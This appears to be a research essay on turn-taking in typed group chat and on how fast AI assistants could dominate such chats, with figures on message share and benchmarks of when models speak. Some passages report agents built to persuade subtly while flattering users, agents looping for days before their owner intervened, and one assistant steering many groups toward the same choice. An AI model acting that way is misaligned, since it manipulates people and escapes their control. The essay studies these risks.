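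In an early pilot study, *The Interactional Organization of Computer Mediated Communication in the College Classroom*, Garcia and Jacobs (1998) videotaped the monitors of three students during a typed class discussion and combined the recordings into one transcript. They called the medium "quasi-synchronous" because everyone receives a posted message at about the same time, but only its author sees it being written. O'Neill and Martin (2003) report in *Text Chat In Action* that Garcia and Jacobs then did a larger study, which found that a person who asks somebody a question in chat selects only a future poster, not the next one. If Marta asks Sam a question, Joel's message about something else can still appear before Sam's answer.

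In typed chat, two people who want an open turn can both start typing, and the one who finishes first appears higher on the screen, even if the other started earlier. Typing speed and message length therefore affect the order of a chat, which puts any participant that can write a paragraph in a second in an unusual position.

### Messages in order of arrival

The server that relays messages between participants usually displays them in the order it receives them, whatever they are replying to, so related messages can be separated. Herring (2013), in *Relevance in computer-mediated conversation*, calls this disrupted adjacency and shows it in Internet Relay Chat, an early system of public chat rooms, using about 60 half-hour samples from 1995 to 1998. In one stretch of seven messages, two pairs of people are talking, a fifth person greets the whole room, and no message answers the one directly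 above it. In a busier room, 11 of 18 consecutive lines are automatic notices about people arriving or leaving, and a user who greets everyone gets a reply 13 lines later.

Messages can also end up next to each other by accident and look like a pair. Markman recorded the screens of six students who were planning a project by typed chat while sitting round the same conference table. One student had asked the others which of two programs they preferred. When nobody answered in the chat, she began to add that both options needed more information. As she typed the last letter, someone else posted a question about the advantages of each program, and her message appeared just below it within the same second. Anyone reading the log would take it for an answer. Garcia and Jacobs had called such accidents phantom adjacency pairs.

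*Analysing Technological Affordances of Online Interactions Using Conversation Analysis* draws on almost 38 hours of one-to-one Facebook chats, 75 in total, which four people recorded on their own screens in 2011 and 2012. In one chat between friends, Isla tells Joe that she still needs to eat and shower, then asks whether she should find out what "the others" want to do. Joe replies "yea you do!" to agree that she needs a shower, but his message appears below her question and looks like an answer to it. The recording shows that he was already typing before the question appeared.

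These examples show why a log is poor evidence of who influenced whom. If Priya posts "the coast would be cheaper" a second after Sam posts "what about the coast?", a reader may think she is following Sam's lead, although she must have started typing before she saw his message.

People don't always keep up with a chat while they write, either. The rules of speech give listeners a reason to follow every turn to its end, but the student whose typing Markman analysed mostly finished what she had planned to post, rarely rewriting it even when new messages had come in. She sometimes repeated what others had just written. She did change course once, deleting the start of what looked like her own opinion and typing "why?" instead, and another student then had to ask "why what?" Markman analysed only one person's turns in detail and presented the results as tentative, so other typists may be more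 attentive.

The amount of confusion this causes seems to depend on the setting. O'Neill and Martin examined chat from online business seminars, mostly three of them, with six to 11 participants each. The participants often discussed several subjects at once but seldom misunderstood which message answered which. In one of the few mix-ups, a participant's message that he could now see a web page appeared just before the organiser's message asking whether he could, and he joked about it. These seminars were small and had a shared purpose, whereas strangers came and went by the minute in Herring's public rooms.

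### Names, quotations and threads

People in chat can't show whom a question is for with a look, as they often can in person, so they write names. *Discourse and organization* (Frobenius and Gerhardt, 2017), a review of research on online interaction, reports that in a Thai chat room that Panyametheekul and Herring studied, addressing someone by name was the most frequent way of giving someone the next turn. Twitter users have used the @-sign for the same purpose.

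Naming is much less common in some other chats. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts*, examined the Multiparty Chat Corpus, a set of group chats in which annotators had marked whom each message was for. About 5 per cent of the messages were for one particular person, and the rest were open to everyone. O'Neill and Martin also found few explicitly addressed exchanges in their seminars. When names did appear, they often came at the start of a new subject or after several unrelated lines, where a reader might otherwise lose track.

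These findings are compatible if people name each other mainly when the screen is crowded. They also show that in chat, unlike in speech, a name points back to an earlier message as well as forward to the next speaker. But naming someone does not guarantee that their message will appear next. If the 95 per cent figure is typical of group chats, most turns in them are open to anyone who wants to post, as with Marta's question about the huts.

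Repeating part of an earlier message also shows which message a reply answers. *Disrupted turn adjacency and coherence maintenance in instant messaging conversations* (Berglund, 2009) studied logs of 120 two-person conversations among international students on a design course. According to Herring's summary, the students connected separated messages by repeating words, substituting related ones, or adding explicit links. When they did none of these, the timing or the fit between question and answer usually made the connection clear. An automatic quotation function copies the earlier message into the reply, so the two appear together even if other messages arrived between them, and people can answer a message that is hours old.

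Quoting also lets a person revive one message and ignore the rest. If Joel's worry about the drive has scrolled out of sight, Sam can quote it to bring it back into the discussion. He can also quote Priya's remark about cheap cottages and ignore Joel's worry. Like formulations in spoken conversation, a quotation selects from what people have said, but it preserves the original words.

The ordinary chat layout shows everyone where the latest message is, but it separates questions from answers. Designers have tried to fix this by changing the layout. Smith, Cadiz and Burkhalter, whose work O'Neill and Martin describe, built a chat program in which people could place a message directly under the one it answered. This kept each thread of related messages together on the screen, but new messages could appear anywhere, so participants no longer had one place to look for them.

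### Seeing that someone is typing

Many chat programs display an icon when another person is typing, which can help people avoid writing at the same time. In the Facebook chats, however, Joe began to type while the icon showed that Isla was already writing, and neither of them treated this as rude. The icon doesn't show what the other person is writing or when it will arrive, so waiting might be a waste of time. It gives people weaker clues than listeners get from an unfinished sentence.

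A program that shows each letter as it is typed removes that uncertainty. Anderson, Beard and Walther (2010), in *Turn-Taking and the Local Management of Conversation*, analysed a conversation among three people using such a program. Frobenius and Gerhardt report that the participants mostly selected themselves, sometimes all typed at once, and then paused for long periods, once for almost 24 seconds, to work out what the others had written. People could see a turn developing but could not stop its author from finishing it, because typing over someone doesn't make their words harder to read. This was a single conversation in an unfamiliar program, but it suggests that chat differs from speech not only because drafts are hidden but also because people typing don't have to compete for the same few seconds, as speakers do.

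### One long message or several short ones

People in a chat can reply only to messages that have already appeared, which gives everyone a reason to post early. *Rhythm and timing in chat room interaction* (Jones, 2013) draws on screen recordings collected from regular users of a Hong Kong chat room where gay men looked for sexual partners. Most turns were one to four words long, and anyone with more to say usually spread it over several messages. Users often had several conversations open at once, and a quick "o" or "ic" (for "I see") showed the other person that they were still paying attention.

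Koivisto and colleagues give an example from a Finnish amateur theatre group on WhatsApp. In three messages sent within 14 seconds, a member called Ilona names a meeting place, asks whether it is still open, and checks that it is. Elsa confirms, and Ilona adds two more messages, one to say "Nice" and one to send people there. Ilona has written five of the six messages (83 per cent) but has done little more than ask one question and act on the answer. If Ilona had combined the first three messages into one, that share would have been 75 per cent with the same wording. Researchers who compare message shares therefore need to know whether people split their messages.

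Splitting a message can also help a person keep the turn. If Priya posts only "So about the train", the others can tell that more is coming and may hold back. Koivisto and colleagues describe research in which people used unfinished messages this way and apparently deterred others from posting in between. This partly recreates projectability, but it relies on the others' restraint, because Joel can still post while Priya is mid-sentence.

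The opposite habit is to pack a greeting, some news and a question into one message. Readers tend to answer the items in order, according to work by Hutchby and Tanna that Frobenius and Gerhardt review. In speech, people usually respond first to whatever came last. People may therefore take longer to answer a question at the end of a long message than one at the end of a long spoken turn.

### Corrections before and after posting

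In chat, people can reword a message before anyone sees it, whereas in speech others can hear a speaker change a sentence halfway through. Meredith and Stokoe (2014), in *Repair*, compared one-to-one Facebook chat with spoken conversation and found that people repair their words in both. As Frobenius and Gerhardt summarise the study, people mostly used visible corrections to fix typing and spelling. While composing, they also changed what a message was doing or the attitude it expressed, and the other person never saw the earlier version. For example, Priya might type "we should book the coast", delete it, and post "has anyone looked at the coast?", so her friends would see only the question.

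The preference for letting people correct themselves seems to carry over to chat. According to the same review, Schönfeldt and Golato found it in German web chats, where one user misspelled a name in a farewell and reposted it with the right spelling 13 lines later. They also found people using repair to enter someone else's exchange. When one woman wrote that she had thought she "was the one" and stopped there, a bystander asked, "what are you?" A request for clarification can take priority over other turns in speech too, but in chat it disrupts the others less because they can keep posting.

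Some groups correct each other for fun, despite the usual preference for letting people correct themselves. In blog comments that Lazaraton studied, readers pretended that the passive voice was the proper style and corrected each other's lapses into the active voice far more often than speakers correct each other in conversation.

### Silence and late answers

If Marta asks Sam a question at the table and he says nothing, everyone can see that he has heard her. In chat, he may be asleep, reading, typing a careful reply, or hoping she will forget, or her message may not have reached him. *Time Will Tell* (Rintel, Pittam and Mulholland, 2003) studied such silences on Internet Relay Chat and found that technical faults looked almost the same as a person's failure to respond. People still held each other responsible for not answering.

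In one of their examples, which Frobenius and Gerhardt reprint, a user asks whether someone called Ran is there, repeats the question with Ran's name in capitals, and finally types "HELLO!" Ran replies that he or she had been looking back through the chat to see what had happened and couldn't keep up. Ran was still expected to explain the silence, even though it came from reading the others' messages rather than ignoring them.

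No single length of silence counts as too long in typed chat. Markman's student asked a question, waited six seconds, and then began to explain it, apparently because she thought nobody had understood. Two people had been typing replies. The users Jones interviewed gave limits ranging from about ten seconds to three minutes, depending partly on how eager they were. One said he tried to imagine whether the other man was chatting to several people or had left the computer. Misreading a delay mattered in that room because a user who felt ignored usually ended the conversation without asking why.

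Friends on their phones may allow much more time. In the Finnish theatre group, one member asked shortly before two o'clock whether anyone wanted to eat together after four. The first reply came nearly 35 minutes later and the second after about an hour, with no reminder in between. Among the Danish 14-year-olds whose text messages Laursen studied, best friends and couples expected answers within minutes, while people who were less close allowed a few hours. Messages sent at night did not require a reply. One boy, who had waited more than three hours for an answer while his girlfriend was at school, wrote to her wondering whether he had been wrong to think she had plenty of time for him. Frobenius and Gerhardt, who review this work, also report an argument that WhatsApp raises expectations by showing when a person is online, because the sender can then rule out that the person is simply offline.

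Most of these cases involve questions to a particular person. When a question is open to the whole group, it is harder to say who should have answered. If Marta asks whether anyone knows when the huts close and gets no reply, she can post again, but she can't hold any one member responsible for not replying.

Silence after a proposal can have more serious consequences. In research on workplace email that Frobenius and Gerhardt also cover, Skovholt and Svennevig found that people who asked for information expected a reply, though they tolerated delay. When people circulated a proposal and asked for comments or corrections, they took silence as acceptance. If friends in a chat do the same, Priya can post a plan for the coast at eleven at night, ask for changes, and by breakfast take Joel's silence as agreement, even though he was asleep. Email and chat differ in pace, so the friends may not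 behave this way, but the example shows how a person could steer a group without persuading or outtalking anyone.

### How unequally people take part

Typed discussion removes some obstacles to speaking up, because nobody can interrupt a shy person and everyone can write at once, but many people still write nothing. The best figures come from DeliData, a collection of 500 typed group discussions with 1,974 participants and 14,003 contributions. The groups worked on the Wason task, a logic puzzle about which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. The average group had about four members and exchanged 28 messages, or about seven per person.

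*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) examined 100 of these groups closely and found that 20.1 per cent of their members never posted. Everyone posted in only 45 groups. The silent members were spread across many groups rather than concentrated in a few that failed to get going. If each member of a four-person group independently had a one-in-five chance of staying silent, everyone would post in 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent, of groups, which is close to the observed 45 per cent.

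One silent member makes a large difference to measures of equality, even if nobody in the group is pushy. If four people share 28 messages equally, each posts seven and the variance is zero. If one posts nothing and the others post nine, nine and ten, the variance is 16.5, though each of those three has about a third of the messages.

Silent members also make it harder to tell what a group has decided. Shao found full agreement in 24 per cent of the groups when counting every member's last recorded answer, and in 57 per cent when counting only members who had posted. Some silent members may have disagreed, and others may have stopped paying attention and left an old answer in place, but the logs don't show which.

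A person with authority can skew a typed discussion much further. In *Pedagogical Implications of Synchronous Computer Chat*, Herring (1999) compared online pharmacology classes with a social chat, using 1,878 messages in total. Each class had a teacher and four or five students, so an equal share for the teacher would have been between a sixth and a fifth of the discussion. Instead, the teachers did most of the "talking", asked most of the questions and decided when to change the subject. They both dominated and steered the discussion, in a medium that some educators had expected to make classrooms less hierarchical. The social chat was more equal, but only about half its messages stayed strictly on topic, compared with more than three-quarters in the classes. Herring saw a tension between equality and coherence. The comparison doesn't show that more of one must mean less of the other, because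 the classes also had a lesson plan and patients to diagnose, which may have kept them on topic.

Rank in the wider society is a poor guide to who will take the most turns in a chat. In *Gender and Turn Allocation in a Thai Chat Room*, Panyametheekul and Herring (2007) found that women posted more often than men and got replies at a higher rate. The researchers had expected otherwise because of women's subordinate status in Thai society. Men were in the minority in the chat room and had to work harder to get a turn.

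People sometimes object to unequal participation. In Markman's student team, the most frequent poster began typing "everyone needs to contribute, please" after two of the other five members had given their views. A third gave theirs before her message appeared. She was appealing to what team members owe each other, not to a rule of turn-taking, and she could do so partly because anyone can see from a chat log exactly who has said nothing.

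### A separate system or a damaged one

Researchers disagree about whether chat is a poor imitation of conversation or a form of talk with its own way of allotting turns. Herring (1999), in *Interactional coherence in CMC*, surveyed research on computer-mediated communication and found that replies were often separated from the messages they answered, exchanges overlapped and topics drifted quickly. Herring argued that the medium was popular despite this incoherence partly because users adapt. Garley (2008), summarising that study, adds that they exploit the incoherence for jokes. In later work, Herring suggested that recreational chat had developed a norm of "loosened relevance", under which people accept replies that would seem disconnected in speech.

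By contrast, in O'Neill and Martin's account, Garcia and Jacobs concluded that typed chat was different from spoken conversation but not impaired. O'Neill and Martin agreed. Some participants in their seminars also had a group audio channel. When they used it, two people would start speaking at once, both stop, and then wait, sometimes leaving silences of 20 or 30 seconds. Without seeing each other, they managed the typed conversation more easily than the spoken one.

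The two sides partly apply different standards. Chat does badly if related turns have to be next to each other, but much better if people only have to understand which turns belong together. The second standard seems fairer, since adjacency matters in speech largely because it helps people understand each other. The small working groups did well by that standard. The case for damage is stronger in crowded public rooms, where people had to work hard to follow a conversation and Ran could not keep up.

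People bring their spoken habits into chat, even though it is a separate system. In one of O'Neill and Martin's seminars, a man joined the discussion by writing "its hard butting in but I'm going to do it". He could not have interrupted anyone, since the software displays one complete message at a time however many people are typing. In speech, everyone present has to work continually to keep to one speaker at a time. Chat software does this automatically, but waiting for someone else to finish a thought is still a matter of manners.

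## What instant, long and multiple posts do to each rule

People in a typed chat reply at similar speeds because they all have to read, think and type. A quick AI assistant can read the whole chat and write a paragraph while a person is still typing the first few words of a reply. None of the turn-taking rules is about speed, but several of them spread the talk among participants only when nobody is much faster than the others.

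### How much faster an assistant is

Palin, Feit and colleagues (2019), in *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?*, found that 37,370 volunteers copying English sentences on their phones averaged 36.2 words a minute. Dhakal, Feit and colleagues (2018), in *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes*, found an average of 51.6 among nearly 169,000 people using ordinary keyboards. At those speeds, a ten-word message takes 17 seconds on a phone and 12 on a keyboard, and a 67-word message takes 111 seconds on a phone and 78 on a keyboard. Real messages take longer because people also have to decide what to say.

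The lengths of ten and 67 words are only illustrative and come from the chat benchmark by Wang and colleagues. Ten is the median for people's own messages, and 67 is the median for messages that participants wrote afterwards, with optional AI help, as examples of what an assistant could usefully have said.

The assistant's speed depends on the model. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* lists a wait of just under two seconds before GPT-5.5 Instant starts to answer, and about 198 seconds for the model at the top of its intelligence ranking. Someone could type 67 words with their thumbs before the slower model started to answer, so the argument about speed applies only to the quick models.

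The chats that Wang and colleagues collected lasted 15 to 25 minutes each and contained 2,194 messages across 35 conversations, or one message every 14 to 24 seconds on average. Five to eight other messages would appear while someone typed 67 words on a phone, but a quick assistant can post a message that long before the next one appears.

### Questions to a named person

If Marta asks Sam whether he can get the Friday off, rule 1a gives the turn to Sam, however long he takes, and an assistant that follows the rule stays quiet. The rule is harder to follow when the assistant could answer in his place. Suppose Marta asks, "Sam, what was the hut like last time?", and two seconds later the assistant posts a summary of the online reviews. Sam can still answer, since a question in chat selects someone to post at some point, not necessarily next. But he has less reason to, and if he doesn't, the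 group won't learn that the hut had mice, which only he could have told them.

*When2Speak* (2026), a dataset for teaching language models when to take part, allows for cases where an agent knows a useful answer but still needs to stay silent, because posting would interrupt the flow or duplicate another participant's role.

Software can easily detect Sam's name. It will have more trouble when Marta writes "can you get the Friday off?" and everyone knows she means Sam because he has the difficult boss. If most group chats resemble those that Liu and colleagues examined, where about 5 per cent of messages were for one particular person, rule 1a protects only a small part of the talk, and most turns would be open even to an assistant that followed the rule scrupulously.

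The assistant can also use rule 1a to pick who should reply. If it ends a post with "Joel, would you rather drive or take the train?", Joel is under some obligation to reply, and his reply will be about transport.

### Open turns and deliberate delays

When nobody has picked the next speaker, whoever starts first gets the turn. Around a table this gives everyone a chance, because people react at similar speeds and someone slightly more eager can start first. Marta left her question about the huts open to anyone. Joel would need at least 17 seconds to type a ten-word answer on his phone, while the assistant took two seconds. Unless it waits, a quick assistant will be first to every open turn it tries to take.

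Answering first matters less in chat than in speech, since Joel can still post his answer afterward. The typist whose screen Markman recorded usually finished what she had planned to write, even after new messages arrived. But the first answer affects what the next messages are about, so by the time Joel posts that one of the huts shuts early, Priya may already be asking about cottages.

A developer can slow the assistant down. *Time to Talk* (2025) describes an agent for typed games of Mafia that waits one second for every word in its message, to imitate typing. A 67-word post then takes 67 seconds, so Joel's ten words appear first. The delay restores some of the advantage that short turns have in speech. But at the pace of the chats above, three to five more messages could appear while the agent waits, so its message may no longer fit the conversation.

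Unlike the turn-taking rules, the same agent's instructions set a target for its share of the messages. When it has posted less than 1/n of the messages, where n is the number of active participants, they encourage it to speak more. Above 1/n, they tell it to listen. For four friends and an assistant, the target would be a fifth of the messages.

Users may not welcome a slower assistant. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), people talked to virtual agents that replied after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. They chose a fast agent as their favorite 31 times out of 54, and a slow one as their least favorite 33 times. These were not group chats, however, and in a group perhaps only one person wants a quick answer.

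Quick replies can also keep people in a discussion. In *AI-human hybrid conversations*, Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) had 221 students discuss Thanksgiving memories in nine online threads over four days. Six of the threads included AI agents with invented names like those of the students, and after every two human comments one agent got a chance to post. Most students who got a reply in under five minutes posted again, but those who waited longer had usually left the thread by the time the reply came. In the threads without AI, nobody got a reply within five minutes. If an AI delays its reply for a long time to let people speak first, those people may therefore have already left.

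### Several messages in a row, and long ones

Rule 1c lets a speaker continue if nobody else starts, and the pause beforehand gives the others a chance to start. In chat, an assistant that needs two seconds per message could post eight messages while Marta types ten words, so hers would come ninth even if she started typing as soon as she could.

A limit on consecutive messages deals with only part of this. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), an experiment with AI agents in group chats, no agent could post more than three messages in a row. On its own, that limit would let one agent write three of every four messages. The experimenters also controlled the timing by having each agent check the chat about every 25 seconds and post with a probability of one half, or once every 50 seconds on average. If people posted every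 14 to 24 seconds, the agent would write between 22 and 32 per cent of the messages.

The pressure for short turns largely disappears, because nobody can interrupt a posted message partway through. People in chats still have other reasons to be brief. If Priya types 67 words in praise of the night train, it takes her nearly two minutes, and the friends may have moved on before she posts. A fast assistant can post a message of that length without the delay.

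Developers can still make an AI assistant write shorter messages, far more easily than a friend can get someone to stop rambling. When Chakraborty and colleagues simulated comments on real Reddit discussions, a model without a persona averaged 79 words per comment, while people averaged 34. When they gave the model personas drawn from actual users, with examples of how those users wrote, its average fell to 36.

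### Replies that return the turn to the assistant

The last-as-next bias favours the person who spoke just before the current speaker as the next speaker. Suppose the assistant mentions cottages, Priya asks how far they are from the sea, and the assistant answers her. Between friends, such an exchange soon ends because somebody gets bored or has something else to do. If an assistant answers every reply, only the people can end the exchange.

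If somebody responds to half of the assistant's messages, and it answers every response, each unprompted message leads on average to one more from the assistant, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on add up to 1. If somebody responds to four out of five, each unprompted message leads on average to four more. So a few unprompted messages can turn into many in a polite group, especially if the assistant keeps asking questions.

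The student experiment contains a hint of this. In threads where the AI agents had no personas, people replied to each other 0.35 times per participant, compared with 0.48 in threads without AI and 0.50 in threads where the agents had personas. The agents without personas asked questions more often, while those with personas more often shared personal experiences. This is consistent with an assistant's questions drawing replies away from other people, but with only three threads of each kind, the difference could easily be due to chance.

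The agents also replied to people whom the other students had ignored. In the threads without AI, 63 per cent of people who posted got no reply, compared with 27 per cent in the threads where agents had no personas. Some of the assistant's extra turns may therefore be ones that nobody else wanted to take.

### Silences and side chats

If an assistant treats silence as an invitation to post, the conversation never lapses. An assistant that posted after every ten minutes of silence, with no other limit, would post 48 times while the friends slept for eight hours. Daytime silences are hard to interpret too. Joel may have lost interest, or he may still be working out how to say that the huts are too expensive.

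People sometimes invite the assistant to speak during a lull. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 18 pairs who held video discussions with a voice agent called Lisa. Some pairs talked so quickly that the agent had no opening, and they ignored its signals that it had something to add. When the conversation slowed, they invited it to speak. One participant said that during lulls they remembered Lisa was at the table and felt they ought to listen.

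Schism holds up better than any of the other checks. If the friends tire of the assistant, all four can move to a second chat without it, which is harder to do in person. But the possibility of a split restrains only a speaker who wants to keep the group together, and an assistant has no such motive unless its makers have given it one. If it posts on a timer, its share of the posts in the old chat will rise as the friends leave.

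Moving to a side chat removes the assistant's messages but not necessarily its influence, because the friends may still consult it separately. In one version of the study by Johnson and colleagues, the agent was absent from the shared conversation, but each participant could talk to it in a private room. One pair had agreed to focus on cultural experiences but switched to trade after consulting the agent. The researchers had designed the agent to be subtly persuasive, and found that its influence tended to go unnoticed in private because the agent also praised the participant's own ideas.

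### Calculating message share and word share

Suppose people post N messages of w words each, and an assistant answers a fraction p of them with messages that are r times as long. The assistant posts pN of the N + pN messages, so its message share is p/(1 + p). It writes pNrw of the Nw + pNrw words, so its word share is pr/(1 + pr). N and w cancel out, so the shares are the same in a short chat and a long one.

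With ten-word human messages and 67-word contributions, r is 6.7, and the formulas give these results:

| Number of assistants | Human messages that each one answers | Combined message share | Combined word share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 27 | 4% | 20% |
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 9% | 40% |
| 1 | 3 in 20 | 13% | 50% |
| 1 | All | 50% | 87% |
| 3 | 1 in 10 | 23% | 67% |

An assistant that posts once for every ten human messages writes 40 per cent of the words. In a group of four friends and one assistant, an equal share would be 20 per cent. The assistant reaches that share of the words when it answers only one human message in 27. If it aimed for 20 per cent of the messages instead, as the Mafia agent would in a group of five, it would answer one in four and write 63 per cent of the words.

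Length matters as much as frequency, because the assistant's word share depends on p times r. If the assistant answers one message in ten, keeping its replies to 20 words cuts its word share from 40 to 17 per cent. These figures are rough because they use median lengths, whereas word totals depend on means. They also leave out the follow-up exchanges described above, which would raise the assistant's share if it answered people's replies more often than their other messages.

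### Whether a long post takes anything from the others

A defender of the assistant could accept all these figures and still deny that it dominates the chat, because its posts don't stop anyone else from posting. At a table, the others have to keep quiet while one person talks. Sacks and colleagues quote Bales, who treats talk as an exercise of power because it uses up the other members' time and attention when they may have things to say themselves. In chat, the assistant's post takes up none of Joel's time for speaking, and he can scroll past it if he doesn't want to give it his attention.

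Members of a group chat no longer have to compete for the floor, but their attention is still limited. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. At that rate, a 67-word post takes each reader about 17 seconds, or 68 seconds in total for four friends. A person would need 111 seconds to type it on a phone, longer than all four spend reading it, and so would have some reason to consider whether it was worth posting. The assistant needs only a few seconds of computing to write the same post, but the friends take just as long to read it.

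On the evening when the assistant wrote 1,200 words and the friends wrote 160, each friend would have needed nearly six minutes to read everything, five of them for the assistant's messages. They could have skipped those, but then they would have had to find each other's short messages among the long ones. Joel's "Bit pricey, the huts" is easy to miss between a packing list and a rainfall chart. If nobody sees it, the assistant has crowded out his turn even though he managed to post it.

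Given this objection, the shares measure only how much an assistant gives people to read. To measure how far it prevents them from taking part, researchers would need to know which messages people read, and which ones they deleted or never started, and an ordinary chat log records neither. An assistant can also steer a chat without giving people much to read, since Priya needed to read only one message to start thinking about the coast.

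### What complaints can do

A person who talks too much may notice the others looking away, or hear a complaint, and feel embarrassed. *Everything Counts* (2025), a study of how people talk with voice agents, contrasts people, who are sensitive to the norms of conversation, with agents that just follow a simple rule, such as speaking after a silence of a certain length. An assistant based on a language model differs from those agents because it reads what people write. If Marta posts "give us a minute", her message becomes part of the model's input, and the assistant may go quiet without having to feel embarrassed.

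Johnson and colleagues observed something similar in speech. When the agent could talk at any time, participants told it to wait, in one case by saying "Hold your horses". The agent's software assessed from the conversation whether a contribution was relevant, so remarks like this affected when it spoke.

The embarrassment was mostly felt by the participants, who said they held back from interrupting or contradicting the agent because people in a group normally hear each other out, and because their partner was watching. One said they feared "the judgment of other humans". In another version of the study, participants could send the agent away from the table, but most pairs that had invited it over kept it there for the whole discussion, even when visibly frustrated. Sending it away could also mean negotiating with the partner. When one participant asked the other, "Why'd you kick her out?",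 the second gave way, despite not wanting the agent there. Text is probably easier to ignore than a voice, but a person in a chat with three friends has more people to offend than a person in a pair.

An assistant doesn't get tired, so it can keep posting after a person whom everyone ignored would have given up. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), somebody prompted two agents on the chat platform Discord to relay each other's messages, and they kept replying for at least nine days before their owner intervened.

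The friends can still ignore the assistant, instruct it, mute it or remove it. Ignoring it ends the exchanges that depend on their replies. It doesn't stop the messages the assistant posts unprompted, unless its software takes the lack of response into account. An instruction can reduce both, as long as the assistant retains it and the friends agree on what they want. If Marta has asked for quiet and Sam then asks for regular weather updates, the assistant has to disobey one of them.

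If Joel can mute the assistant on his own phone, he can do so without anyone's permission, but he will then see Priya praising a cottage he has never heard of. Removing the assistant from the chat is the most reliable remedy because it prevents further posts, however the assistant would have responded to a complaint. It requires someone with the power to do it and enough agreement that the others don't add the assistant back. It also can't undo a suggestion the group has already taken up.

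### Many assistants in one chat, or one assistant in many

Suppose Marta, Priya and Sam each add a different assistant to the chat, and each assistant answers one human message in ten. Together the assistants produce 23 per cent of the messages and 67 per cent of the words. A limit on each assistant wouldn't prevent this because none of them posts often, so the friends would need a limit on the combined total. Three assistants that agree may also look like a majority, which could help them steer the group whatever their share.

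Those totals assume that the assistants answer only people. If each one also answers a tenth of the other assistants' messages, the combined shares rise to 27 and 72 per cent. If each of k assistants answers a fraction p of the others' messages, each assistant's message draws an average of (k − 1)p replies from the others. Their exchanges die out if that average is below 1, but can continue indefinitely without a human message if it is above 1. Three assistants reach 1 when each answers half of the messages it sees from the others, and two reach it when each answers all of them. The last-as-next bias makes continued exchanges more likely, because an assistant tends to answer replies to its own messages.

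Such loops occur in real software. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) attributes 47 of the endless loops it reports, or 69 per cent, to three causes, one of which is chat among several agents with no limit on the number of turns.

A single assistant present in many chats can influence many groups without dominating any of them. Suppose it posts once in each of 10,000 groups planning October trips, mentioning the coast. If one group in ten changes its plans as a result, 1,000 groups go to the coast, though no group has seen anything unusual. The turn-taking rules can't limit this because they operate within one conversation, among people who can see what the others are doing. A person would have to join all 10,000 chats to have the same opportunity.

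How much this matters depends on whether the assistant tends to suggest the same things to different groups. Chakraborty and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from their simulations, where they scored how similar in meaning the comments in each discussion were. The average similarity was 0.225 for human comments, 0.541 for comments from the model without personas, and 0.458 for comments from the model with personas. It was 0.321 on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents built on various models write all the posts. These scores only compare comments within a discussion, but a model that repeats itself within one chat may well repeat itself across chats too.

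In the student experiment, however, people's own comments became more varied when AI agents took part, and their average similarity fell from 0.40 to about 0.30. An assistant could therefore broaden each chat while bringing the same few ideas to thousands of them.

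## Benchmark tests of when models choose to speak

An assistant fast enough to take every open turn in the friends' chat can still let most of those turns pass, depending on how well its model judges when to speak. Researchers study this with benchmarks, fixed sets of conversations on which they can compare many models. They usually stop a conversation after some message and have the model choose whether to speak. In some tests the models speak far too often, and in others they stay silent half the times they should speak.

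### Placing a single useful message

The chats Wang and colleagues collected form a benchmark called PITCH, which separates the timing of a message from its content. The model receives a finished message and only chooses when to post it.

Eighty-nine people, in groups of two to four, planned a trip or an event, or discussed a research question, in unscripted typed chats. Afterwards, the members of each group reread their chat and wrote factual messages that could have helped, such as a list of cheaper seafood restaurants in Boston. For each message, members marked the turn it should ideally follow and a range of acceptable turns, or said that it should not appear. They then saw each other's choices and could revise their own. The 35 chats yielded 384 messages and 1,091 judgments.

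Members agreed fairly well on the window but not on the exact turn. For 77 per cent of the messages, everyone who placed the message accepted at least one turn in common, but for only 30 per cent did they all choose the same ideal turn. Some of the disagreement is reasonable, since a message can be useful in more than one place. One group's members placed a suggestion about snacks either where food first came up or where the group returned to it much later, and it would have helped at both points. Wang and colleagues therefore give a model credit for matching any member's ideal turn or, on a looser measure, for speaking within any member's window.

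Wang and colleagues tested 15 models, most of them with and without extended reasoning, for 28 configurations in total. There were three set-ups. In the live one, the model sees the chat one message at a time and says yes or no to posting at that point, and its first yes is final. In the delayed one, it sees five more messages before it has to decide whether to post at a given turn. In the easiest, it reads the whole chat and picks where to post. Lay people who had not been in the chats also did the live task, for a small payment and a bonus for good placements.

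| | Matches someone's ideal turn | Falls in someone's window |
|---|---|---|
| Models, whole chat | 57.8% | 92.7% |
| Models, five messages' delay | 22.4% | 52.2% |
| Models, live | 19.0% | 50.5% |
| Lay people, live | 23.7% | 53.7% |
| Random turn | 3.7% | 25.5% |

Nearly all the serious errors in the live set-up were posts made too early. The models posted before anyone's window had opened in 46.4 per cent of cases, and after every window had closed in only 1.0 per cent. Lay people posted too early in 39.7 per cent of cases. On average, the models posted about a quarter of the way through a chat, while the members' preferred place was about halfway through.

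These averages cover very different models. The best configuration, Gemini 3.6 Flash with reasoning, matched an ideal turn 32.8 per cent of the time, comfortably more often than the lay people, while the worst did so 6.2 per cent of the time. So the typical model did worse than a lay person, but a developer could choose one that does better.

Models probably post too early partly because the task requires them to correctly decide not to post many times in a row. Suppose the window opens after 20 messages and the model has a 3 per cent chance of wrongly answering yes after each one. It will post too early with probability 1 − 0.97²⁰, or 46 per cent. An assistant that has something ready to post and checks the chat after every message faces the same difficulty. This difficulty may also explain why lay people did badly.

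The models' stated reasons suggest another cause. Wang and colleagues used another model to classify the justifications that 13 of the models gave when they posted. According to that classification, the models argued only that the message was relevant in 92.8 per cent of cases, argued that the moment was right in 7.0 per cent, and weighed the option of waiting in 0.14 per cent. The last figure covers only decisions to post, so it leaves out any occasion when a model thought about waiting and did so. But the first figure suggests that the models treat relevance as a sufficient reason to speak. The turn-taking rules allow this, because anyone may take an open turn, even if the message would fit much better ten turns later.

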